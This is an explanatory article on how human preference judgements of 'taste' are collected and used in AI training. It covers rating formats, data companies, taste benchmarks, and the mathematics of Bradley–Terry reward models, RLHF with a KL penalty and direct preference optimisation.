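# Taste in AI Training: How Human Preference Judgements Shape What Models Produce

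## What does "taste" mean in AI training?

In AI training, taste is the ability to tell better work from worse, or to produce better work, when there is no correct answer to check against. This applies to pictures, short stories, web pages and plans for experiments. Developers cannot write down a rule for quality in this kind of work, so they collect people's judgements, train a model to predict them, and train other models to produce work that the first model scores highly.

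Poetry is a convenient example of taste. Surge AI, a company that supplies AI laboratories with human judgements, works with poets and other published writers. Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes the job: they see two machine-written poems side by side on a screen, rate and comment on each, then move on to the next two. Nathan Lambert gives an example pair in *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject. In February 2025 he asked two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Both poems describe the fish as "bright and bold". One is in neat couplets and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes more loosely and mentions curved glass, a three-second memory and fish flakes. Readers who want music will probably prefer the couplets, while those who want a concrete picture of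 a fish in a bowl will prefer the other, and neither preference is wrong.

By contrast, if a model answers that 17 times 24 is 408, a few lines of code can compare that with the right answer and return a 1 or a 0. Engineers call this kind of signal a verifiable reward. Another example is a software test that the model's program either passes or fails. Such checks take very little computation and give the same result every time, so a developer can run them millions of times during training. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book, Lambert treats preferences as the fallback for tasks such as writing poems, where there is no right answer to check against.

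Many requests mix the two. One of Lambert's examples is a request for a description of the ocean in all lowercase letters. Code can check that the letters are lowercase, but a reader has to judge whether the description is good.

### From a judgement to a training signal

A language model goes through two broad stages of training. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the internet. (Image generators learn from pictures and their captions.) The model can then imitate many styles, but it has no particular leaning towards good poems over bad ones, because the collection contains plenty of both. The second stage, post-training, shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers a question, lays out a page, or phrases a sentence. Developers give the model examples of good answers, use verifiable rewards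 where they have them, and rely on human judgement for the rest.

Those people, called raters, may be poets, designers, contract workers with no special background, or chatbot users who get two answers and click on one. They usually compare two outputs for the same request and pick the better one. The two outputs and the record of the choice make up a preference pair. Raters often leave scores and comments too, but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the record to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on it, which discards the raters' reasons.

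Developers can't have a poet judge every poem a model generates in training, so they fit a second model, the reward model, to the preference pairs. It takes a request and an output and returns a number. The fitting adjusts it until the outputs that raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. It can then score poems that no rater has read. According to Lambert, that single number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and even the interface in which the rater made the choice.

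Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses the reward model to train another model. That model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Over many rounds, the model's poems become more like those that score highly. Nick Heiner, who heads Surge's work on training environments, told Fast Company that RLHF is the key post-training method for taste. The method is indirect, because the model learns mostly from a prediction of what the raters would have chosen.

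### Three uses of the word

In its most familiar sense, "taste" means aesthetic judgement of pictures, prose and design, and companies use the word this way in their advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement described the new model as "more tasteful and creative" in professional tasks and said it produced better interfaces, slides and documents. A spokesperson told Axios for *AI's taste test* (2026) that the word meant the outputs came closer to "what an experienced practitioner in that domain would consider great work". Programmers also apply the word to code, and an Anthropic product page credits an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.1, with "improved code taste". The word makes sense for code because two programs can pass the same tests even though one is much easier to read and maintain.

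"Taste" can also mean the preferences that a reward model learns and passes on to the model being trained. The start-up Traverse uses the word in roughly this way on Y Combinator's *Traverse* page, where it offers laboratories training data with which their models can "acquire taste". In this sense, the word is neutral. If raters tend to pick longer answers, the reward model will probably acquire a taste for length, even if none of the raters would defend that preference.

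Research taste is the ability to recognise or propose worthwhile research before anyone knows the results. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, takes the phrase from the researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that people still have better research taste than models, for example in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. It adds that models may eventually get good at this too, as they have with other capabilities they once lacked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) draws a similar line without using the word "taste", saying that people at OpenAI still judge which ideas and results to pursue. The investor Marc Andreessen seems to mean something similar when he denies that AI has taste, since Axios reports that he means it cannot yet pick the best companies to back.

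Unlike judgements about poetry, some judgements about research can later be checked against results, which matters for training. An experiment works or fails, and other researchers build on the paper or ignore it. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) relies on this and builds its answer key from publication records in six disciplines. But those records arrive long after someone has had to decide whether to run the experiment. When that decision is made, a research proposal has to be judged much as a poem is, without a known outcome to check against.

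### Judging and producing

Telling good work from bad and making good work are separate abilities. A reward model, for example, can rank poems but can't write them. RLHF depends on a similar gap in people, who find it "far easier to judge than to generate", as Lambert puts it. A rater who could never have written the better goldfish poem can still pick it out, and training can use many such choices to produce a model that writes.

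A model can also produce presentable work without being good at judging it. Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, who leads AI research at the design-software company Figma, told Fast Company that off-the-shelf models often cannot judge design quality reliably, though the same kind of model will produce a web page on request. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports a comparable result for research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and the study tested whether models would pick the same proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for a human researcher. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about ten points either way, so even the top score is hard to tell from luck. Two other models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance even though they were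 at the frontier on general tests of agentic work.

*DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six commercial image generators produce designs. It derived 403 briefs from award-winning posters, packaging, books and other work. Each brief gives a design's subject and purpose and generally leaves composition, colour and typography open. Each generator made one image per brief. A judge model then scored every generated image and every award-winning original on five dimensions, one image at a time and without being told who made it. All six generators scored below the originals on creative originality, but one, ArtArk, scored above them overall.

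That last result deserves some suspicion, since the project's code is in a repository under ArtArk's name. A bigger worry is that all the scores come from a single model. The test of whether models can produce good design therefore assumes that a model can recognise it, an ability Figma finds unreliable. The originality result is a little easier to believe, because it held for all six generators on both the posters and the wider set of designs, but it depends on the same judge.

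### How the word came into AI

The researchers who developed RLHF first wrote about preferences rather than taste, and early papers often called the method reinforcement learning from human *preferences*. According to Lambert, it arose because in many domains nobody could design a good reward function, the formula that tells the training algorithm how well the model has done. People could recognise good behaviour without being able to specify it. Researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, hoped to use human preferences to reach targets as complicated as "human values". In 2022 OpenAI released its instructions to the raters for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, who had to rank answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.

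Training-data companies were soon recruiting for literary judgement. In 2023 the news site Rest of World found firms such as Scale AI and Appen advertising for poets, novelists and playwrights, some of them to work in Hindi and Japanese, according to Techdirt's *Silicon Valley Starts Hiring Poets To Fix Shitty Writing By Undercooked “AI”*. The vocabulary of taste had reached product launches by August 2025, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* praised the model for "intuitively and tastefully turning ideas into reality" in building websites and games. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 tasteful eight months later.

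In 2026 taste became a commercial product. Taste Labs, a start-up that collects expert judgements of design, launched in June with $18.5 million in seed funding and a team of 20, and was already working with leading laboratories, according to the conference organiser AI Engineer. Surge AI put taste first among the qualities that professional writers judge for its leaderboard, *Hemingway-bench*. Four benchmarks followed: Anthropic's TASTE in August, TasteBench and SciTaste-Bench in October, and DesignTaste in November.

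Fast Company offers a plausible reason for the timing. A few years earlier, image models struggled to draw hands with the right number of fingers. Once they could mostly do that, the remaining challenge was to make pictures worth looking at. Fashion surely played a part too. Hunter Walk, a partner at the investment firm Homebrew, told Axios that the word had lost all meaning and that many people using it were trying to seem hip.

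### Whose approval counts

Walk has a point, though the problem is more that "taste" has several meanings than that it has none. A model with taste might be one whose work pleases a particular person, pleases most people, or would win the approval of good judges, and work that meets one of these standards can fail another. In the eighteenth century, David Hume and Immanuel Kant were already writing about how far a judgement of taste can be more than a personal liking.

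Krea, a company that makes image tools, wants to capture individual taste. It has released a model that designers can adjust to their own taste, according to Fast Company. Poetry again illustrates the difference between most people's taste and that of good judges. In 2024 Porter and Machery showed non-expert readers poems by famous writers alongside ChatGPT's imitations. The readers often could not tell which was which, and they rated the machine's poems as more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound, as the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* recounts. *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) judges the machine's verse much more harshly. Ernest Davis is a computer scientist, so it is fair to ask what makes him a better judge of poetry than the study's readers, and the difficulty is more or less in deciding who counts as a good judge.

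Training on preference pairs from those readers would push a model towards the ChatGPT poems, while training on pairs from Davis would push it away from them. The fitting procedure works equally well on either set, so the developer decides which preferences the model learns by choosing the raters.

Amplify Partners, an investor in Taste Labs, argues firmly that the aim is to find the people whose judgements best predict quality, and that the average person's opinion is irrelevant. This is circular, because to learn whose judgements predict quality, a company needs a measure of quality that does not itself come from somebody's judgement, and where such a measure exists the company hardly needs the judges. Amplify concedes that the problem has no clean solution. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026), the paper behind TasteBench, defines taste more narrowly, as telling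 good from bad under an explicit rubric of craft, coherence and fit to the brief. This definition usefully separates taste from clicks and shares, which the paper warns against mistaking for quality, but it leaves whoever writes the rubric to decide what counts as good. Heiner made a similar point about Surge's own work, saying that the result depends on the taste of the experts, the people in charge of them and the person running data production.

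## How are judgements of taste collected from people?

What a model learns depends on both who the raters are and what the developer asks them. A poet reading the two goldfish poems will produce different data depending on the question.

| Format | Example of a record | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Poem A: 7 out of 10 | Whether one rater's 7 means the same as another's |
| Choice between two | A beats B | How much better A is, and whether either poem is any good |
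| Ranking | A, then C, then B | The size of the gaps |
| Score per criterion | A: rhythm 8, imagery 4 | How the rater weighs rhythm against imagery |
| Written critique | "The second verse is padding" | A simple number to train on |
| Expert's edit | A, with the second verse cut | Better poems that no edit of A would reach |
| Traces left anyway | A: 212 upvotes | Why people voted, and how many never saw B |

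Many products collect only a thumbs up or down, according to Lambert, and image generators usually show several pictures and record which one the user picks. A comparison can also record how strong a preference is. Raters for early versions of Claude compared each pair of responses on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they always had to favour one.

Researchers disagree about whether to allow ties. *DesignPref* (2025), a study of screen layouts, gave designers a four-point scale with no neutral option, which was meant to draw out even subtle preferences. Baig and colleagues, who built Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, instead told their researchers to mark the two options as roughly equal if they felt 50/50. Forcing a choice picks up faint preferences, but a faint preference is recorded the same way as a random choice, and it takes several more raters to tell them apart.

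### Why comparisons are usually steadier than ratings

Suppose a strict critic gives two poems 2 and 3 out of 5, and a generous critic gives the same poems 4 and 5. They agree about which poem is better, but their ratings differ by two points on each. If the strict critic had read only the better poem and the generous critic only the worse one, the worse poem would have scored higher. Asking each critic to compare the two poems avoids this problem, because neither has to decide how good a poem must be to earn a 3.

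Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested whether the format of a judgement affects the result. Fifteen experts on Chinese painting worked in three panels of five, and each panel judged 50 paintings on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, so any difference between the results had to come from the format.

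The researchers ranked the paintings from these comparisons using Elo, a rating method from chess. Every painting starts with 1,500 points. The difference in points between two paintings gives each an expected result *E* between 0 and 1. After the comparison, a painting's score changes by *K*(*o* − *E*), where *o* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how much scores can change. With *K* at 32, a painting that beats one with the same score gains 16 points, while a painting that beats one with a much lower score gains almost nothing.

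The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than from ratings. On Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697. All five experts agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 29% when the researchers inferred each expert's preferences from their ratings. The gap tended to be wider for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

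Differences in how people use the scale are a likely cause. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. Ties caused the same problem to a lesser degree, since some experts never used them and one used them for about a quarter of pairs. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the other experts.

Comparisons were steadier than ratings but took much more work. The experts made 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons, which covered only half of the possible pairs. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgements, so the extra data does not explain it. But a developer still has to pay for enough comparisons to connect all the outputs.

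Comparisons also don't measure absolute quality. Fifty masterpieces and fifty student exercises could produce identical rankings. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the ratings for a few paintings that the experts had rated almost identically, at levels 2, 3 and 4, and used them to place the ranking on the five-point scale. With these anchors, two ways of calculating the scores differed by 0.16 points on average. Without them, the difference was 0.28, although the order of the paintings barely changed.

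Audio is a partial exception to the rule because a listener has to hear one answer before the other. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared preferences for written and spoken answers, warns that two-way choices are especially open to a recency effect that nobody can correct afterwards. It recommends rating audio on a continuous scale.

### Asking for more than a verdict

A designer who prefers one poster to another may like its colours but dislike its lettering, which a single choice between the two doesn't show. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) split the question of preference into nine in *TASTE*, a dataset that shares only its name with Anthropic's benchmark. Ten professional designers judged images from four generators. Five judged them on criteria such as mood and colour harmony, and the other five on how faithfully they followed a description. The designers first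 saw only the brief, with a twenty-second countdown to keep them from skipping it. They then compared all six possible pairs of images, clicking "I prefer left" or "I prefer right" for each.

The five designers often disagreed. They split 3–2 on 47% of image pairs and were unanimous on 17%. Random choices would give 62.5% and about 6%, so the designers shared some preferences, but these figures imply that two designers picked the same image only about 58% of the time on average. Agreement was highest, at about 61%, on whether the image contained the text the brief asked for, and lowest, at about 55%, on colour harmony. Each criterion had its own 80 briefs, so the data cannot show how a designer weighed colour against lettering in the same image.

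Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, in which 28 creative professionals chose between outputs, rated them from 1 to 5 and explained their choices. The professionals agreed more about whether an output followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. Rating these qualities separately also showed differences between models that a single score would have hidden. At the final stage of work on advertising images, Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3 Image scored almost the same for following the prompt (4.00 and 4.03), but Seedream scored 3.90 for visual appeal and Gemini scored 2.97.

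Scores can measure how much people disagree, but written reasons can explain why. One reviewer in that study called an advertising image "editorial and stylish" while another thought it looked cheap. They were probably responding to the same heavy styling. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) required raters to explain every choice in two or three sentences, partly because a choice without reasons might reflect a misunderstood task or a near-tie. Raters could get a chatbot to write these explanations, so the researchers had to screen for that.

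An expert's edit is even more specific, because it marks the faulty passage and supplies a better one. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trains reward models on 1,282 machine-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. It treats each edited version as preferred to its original and adds a score from 1 to 10 for both. Since the two versions share most of their content, the difference between them is easier to attribute to the writing. However, an edit starts from the machine's draft, so a writer can remove a cliché from a dull story and the story may still be dull.

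Traces such as votes and citations are the cheapest source of judgements because they already exist. *LitBench* draws 43,827 training pairs of stories from Reddit, where readers vote posts up and down, and other projects use citations to judge research. But nobody asked the Reddit readers to compare the two stories in a pair, and a story posted early in the day or by a popular author can collect votes that have little to do with its prose.

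### Experts or a crowd?

Crowd workers cost less than experts, but whether they can replace experts seems to depend on the task. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared the two groups' assessments of supportive conversations. The median agreement between crowd workers and experts was 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Crowd workers also gave higher average scores on 18 of 21 components, perhaps because they credited a speaker's good intentions while experts looked at what the speaker had expressed.

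*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) reports a better result for charts and dashboards. On a five-point scale, crowd ratings differed from the experts' by 0.54 to 0.59 points on average, less than they differed from the crowd's own average. If most charts deserve about a 3, a rater who always answers 3 will be close to the experts without being able to tell a good chart from a bad one. The agreement measure in the empathy study gives no credit for that, so the two results contradict each other less than they seem to.

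Some writing studies collect judgements from both trained writers and general readers and keep the two sets separate. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), 28 trained writers and 131 members of the public compared passages without knowing that some came from a machine. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* had three trained writers and about 20 general readers judge each pair, and measured agreement within each group. Pooling the votes could have let the general readers outvote the writers when the two groups disagreed.

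More raters per item also make the data more reliable, but they cost more. *Same Words, Different Judgments* puts moderate reliability at three or four raters per item, which costs roughly three times as much as a single rater, and good reliability at about nine times the cost of a single rater.

### How the data companies work

Most commercial preference data comes from companies that recruit raters and sell their judgements to AI laboratories. At Surge, poets compare machine-written poems. Fast Company also describes designers comparing homepage layouts, architects choosing a material for an east-facing wall and filmmakers picking a lens for a scene. Contra, a hiring platform for creative freelancers, opened a similar business in 2026 and says its network has more than 1.7 million people. Its chief executive, Ben Huffman, says that those at the high end of their fields can make around $50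 to $250 an hour. The designers Contra recruited for Zhu and colleagues' dataset averaged about $90 an hour.

The companies also check the raters. Surge's Nick Heiner described a system in which one group of experts does the work, a second group reviews it, and someone reviews the reviewers and demotes those who do it badly. This is a sensible way to catch carelessness, but in matters of taste it is hard to tell a careless rater from an unusual one. Five designers judged aesthetics for Zhu and colleagues, and on every criterion the two who disagreed most included the same designer. That designer may have rushed, or may have disliked what the others admired after careful thought, and the agreement figures would look the same either way. The researchers did not suggest excluding the designer. They suggested collecting a second round of judgements or giving more weight to the pairs on which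 the panel agreed, though the weighting would still reduce an unusual rater's influence.

Fast Company lists other decisions made before anyone rates anything: the wording of the instructions, the criteria for choosing experts, the weight given to each person's choices, and whether layouts appear side by side or in a carousel. According to Lambert, the laboratory and the supplier agree on detailed instructions that people outside the laboratory normally never see. He describes a typical contract of about $500,000 in which the buyer discards much of the first batches while it is still narrowing its goals. The discarded judgements may have been sincere, but they no longer matched what the laboratory wanted, so the remaining data reflects the laboratory's taste as well as the raters'.

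For Surge AI's writing leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, professional writers made more than 5,000 blind comparisons, scored each answer on eight qualities, including coherence and humour, and explained their decisions. Surge presents the leaderboard as an argument for this slow and expensive process over the alternatives. It says that checklists measure only whether a model followed the instructions, and that users of the public leaderboard LMArena often vote after a few seconds and so reward polish. It also says that the automatic grader behind another leaderboard, EQ-Bench, agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time".

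Surge sells expert judgement, so it has an incentive to criticise cheaper methods. It offers no timing data for the claim about LMArena, and "as little as" suggests that 43% is the grader's worst result, not its usual one. The examples are more persuasive. In one, the automatic grader strongly preferred a story that a professional writer had criticised for using four metaphors in its first five sentences. However, Surge chose its judges partly by their scores on its own platform, so whoever marked their earlier work presumably shaped the "expert" standard.

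### The AI Safety Taste Evaluation

Anthropic's benchmark, published in August 2026, describes in unusual detail how such judgements are made and how far they can be trusted. Baig and colleagues recruited 10 researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. These researchers read 135 machine-written proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, with four people reading each set of three.

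The four researchers first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal. They gave each one an overall score from 1, for typical language-model output, to 5, for something an experienced full-time researcher might have written. They also scored its direction and its method, ranked the three proposals, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements for about another four minutes per proposal. Afterwards each researcher revised their own scores, without having to reach a consensus.

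The study measured agreement between pairs by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers who had not been in the same conversation. Before the discussions, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion.

The conversations can't be credited with the whole improvement. Agreement across all the revised judgements, at every level of confidence, was 49%, and agreement among strong-confidence judgements was already 59% before anyone spoke. The rise from 59% to 68% could be luck, since it rests on 70 comparisons before the conversations and 58 after. Talking may have helped mainly by showing people which of their opinions deserved confidence. It does seem to do more than averaging the two partners' original scores, which gave only 57%.

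Claude Fable 5 used transcripts of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements between the researchers by their apparent main cause. In 23% the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would generalise, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Misreading accounted for 17%, ignorance of earlier work for 9% and confusing text for 6%. So roughly a third of the disagreements came from problems that more time or clearer writing might have fixed, and a larger share were differences of judgement.

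For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if the same researcher had scored both with strong confidence and at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten appearances, because one had turned up in 40 of the 166 pairs. This left 92 pairs. In 74 of them, the proposals answered different research questions, so nobody had compared them side by side, and the preference was inferred from the researcher's two separate scores.

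This made human agreement hard to estimate, since often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team simulated one. For each proposal, they drew a score from someone in the other discussion pair, then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal was also the benchmark's choice, leaving out ties. Agreement was 77%, based on 85 pairs. They think this slightly understates real agreement, because the two scores may come from a strict rater and a generous one, a problem that comparisons avoid. When they used only people who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covered just 50 pairs, as Baig and colleagues explain in their summary. Without the four most frequent proposals, it was about 70%. The human standard is therefore between 70% and 83%, measured on people who had discussed the proposals with a partner.

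#### How the models scored

Claude Fable 5 had the best score, 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way. Kimi K3 followed with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%, and the lowest of the 19 models scored 41%. If all 19 had answered by coin flip, the top score would also have been about 60% on average.

There are better reasons to think Fable 5 has some ability here. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it reached 69% on pairs that answered different research questions when it could see those questions. But the ranking of the models is not very reliable, because it changed with the task. In the main test, each model predicted a particular researcher's judgement. When the models gave their own opinions instead, Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, ahead of Fable 5.

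Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, though Fable 5's changed by only about four. The study averaged both orders to reduce this effect. The models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the research question. Like the researchers, they were told to judge the proposal on its merits, but when both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on how well the proposals answered it. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a developer could easily test for it elsewhere.

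### Keeping only the clear cases

Filtering gave the benchmark much cleaner labels but removed most of the data. Among confident, revised judgements about proposals for the same question, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 68% to 83%. Four people judged three possible pairs for each of 45 questions, and only 19 of their roughly 540 judgements passed both the confidence and the gap tests.

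Some of the improvement is almost automatic, because people agree more when the difference is obvious. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), raters who judged which of two captions better fitted its image agreed 95% of the time, partly because the captions in many pairs differed greatly in quality. A high agreement rate can therefore come from careful raters or from easy questions. A model that matched the researchers on Anthropic's benchmark would have shown it can recognise a clearly better proposal, but it might still not help a research team choose between two good ones, which is when the team is more likely to want advice.

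The confidence filter also gives some researchers more influence than others. Two of the ten supplied 65 of the 92 final labels, and four supplied none. Other researchers' scores support most of those labels, so they reflect more than two people's opinions, but the benchmark still consists mainly of cases on which those two felt sure. They may have felt sure more often because of expertise or simply because of temperament.

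Hopkins and colleagues argue for keeping disagreements in the data. When professionals differ about style, they say, users should be able to steer the model, and averaging or discarding the judgements hides where users need that control. This argument suits Contra, where they work, because it creates demand for many professional opinions on the same image, but it is still a good argument for training data. In Zhu and colleagues' dataset, designers split 3–2 on nearly half the pairs. Zhu and colleagues kept those pairs and trained a small model to predict the share of designers who chose each image, giving more weight to pairs with stronger agreement. The model therefore learns from a 3–2 split that the two images are about equally good.

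## How do preference judgements change what a model produces?

RLHF can turn a slight preference among raters into something the trained model does almost every time. The size of this effect depends largely on one number that the developer chooses.

### From choices to scores

A rater who picks one goldfish poem over another doesn't give either poem a score, so developers have to infer the scores from the choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score *r* and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

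P(A beats B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), turns any number into a probability. Here exp(*z*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *z*. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. The gap can also be calculated from how often raters prefer one option. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, where ln is the natural logarithm. Elo, the method that ranked the Chinese paintings, uses the same formula in different units, and a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

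To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a final layer that turns a request *x* and an output *y* into a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). They then adjust the model to reduce a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the preference pairs:

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*c) − *r*(*x*, *y*r))

In this formula, *y*c is the output the rater chose and *y*r is the one the rater rejected. If the model gives both the same score, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen output scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Developers typically go through the data only once, because the model starts to memorise particular pairs with more passes.

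This formula penalises confident mistakes heavily, which keeps the gap between scores in line with how far raters agree. Suppose that raters split 60–40 between two poems. A gap of 0.405 gives an average loss of 0.67, while a gap of 2 gives 0.93, because the larger gap raises the loss on the 40% of choices that the model gets wrong. A well-fitted reward model therefore keeps a slight preference slight, and the exaggeration happens at a later stage.

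In *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature". It places every output on a single scale, so it cannot represent raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It also treats a 60–40 split the same way whether all the raters are unsure or two groups firmly disagree. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why a formula developed for matching players in games should work here, since raters compare each answer with very few others. A chess player's rating is based on many games, but a poem may appear in only one pair, so the reward model has to make up for the missing comparisons by treating similar poems alike.

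Some developers have tried to use how strongly people prefer an answer, as well as which answer they prefer. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap in the loss, so that a strongly preferred answer had to outscore the other by more. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains, according to Lambert.

### From scores to a trained model

The next step changes the model that writes the poems. Researchers call this model the policy and write it as π, so that π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that it produces output *y* when it receives request *x*. RLHF adjusts π to make this quantity as large as possible:

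average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − β × KL(π ‖ πref)

The first term is the average score of the model's outputs for the training requests. The second is a penalty for moving away from πref, a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures the distance between the two models. It is the average of ln(π(*y*|*x*) / πref(*y*|*x*)) over the trained model's outputs, and it equals zero when the models are identical. The developer chooses β, the positive penalty per unit of distance.

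In practice, the software subtracts β times the logarithm above from each poem's score, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses the result. Early language-model systems generally used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) as the algorithm.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model near the kinds of output on which the reward model is accurate. Further away, scores can rise while the output gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. The penalty also preserves variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring output every time, even if the reward model is perfect. For example, everyone who asked for a poem about goldfish would get the same one.

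With the penalty, the problem has an exact solution:

π\*(*y*|*x*) = πref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*)

Each output's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by *Z*(*x*), the sum of these products over every possible output. Dividing by *Z*(*x*) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The proof starts by moving the penalty inside the average, which makes the objective the average of *r* − β ln(π/πref). Writing *r* in terms of π\* turns this into −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β ln *Z*(*x*). The last term doesn't depend on π, so training can't change it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the objective is largest when π equals π\*.

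### How 60% becomes 98%

Suppose a model writes only two kinds of goldfish poem, neat couplets and looser rhymes, and at first writes them equally often. Raters prefer the couplets 60% of the time, so every poem in couplets scores 0.405 more than every loose one. With β at 0.1, the solution multiplies the odds of couplets by exp(0.405/0.1), which is about 58. The trained model therefore writes couplets about 98% of the time, even though raters chose the looser rhymes 40% of the time.

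A larger β softens the effect:

| β | Odds of A multiplied by | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |

At a β of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. Below 1 it exaggerates the majority's preference, and above 1 it weakens it. These values assume scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two laboratories that both use 0.1 may be optimising for their raters' preferences to quite different degrees.

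Each figure in the table is the point at which the penalty balances the reward. At 98%, the model writes couplets about twice as often as it did at the start, which lowers their score by 0.07 points. It writes looser rhymes about 29 times less often, which raises theirs by 0.34. Together these changes cancel the couplets' lead of 0.405, so writing couplets even more often would gain nothing.

The result also depends on how likely each output was before preference training. If couplets had made up only 1% of the original model's poems, the same scores and β would raise them to 37%. An output that started with zero probability would stay at zero. On this account, preference training mainly changes how often a model does things it could already do. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, similarly compares post-training as a whole to a Formula 1 team improving a car around a fixed chassis over a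 season.

Real training only approximates the solution. Korbak and colleagues describe π\* as a target that the model may be unable to represent exactly, and the algorithm must approach it using a limited number of sampled outputs. Developers can also stop training early. A particular model may therefore end up well short of the 98%, but training still pushes toward it, so a model can lose variety even when its reward model has measured the raters' preferences correctly.

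### Training without a separate reward model

RLHF is awkward to run. Developers have to train a reward model and then generate fresh outputs throughout the reinforcement learning stage, and the process can be unstable. In May 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced a simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model directly on the preference pairs.

They started from the exact solution and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the two models:

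*r*(*x*, *y*) = β ln(π\*(*y*|*x*) / πref(*y*|*x*)) + β ln *Z*(*x*)

Nobody can calculate *Z*(*x*) for a language model in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But it has the same value for both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(*y*c|*x*) / πref(*y*c|*x*)) − β ln(π(*y*r|*x*) / πref(*y*r|*x*)))

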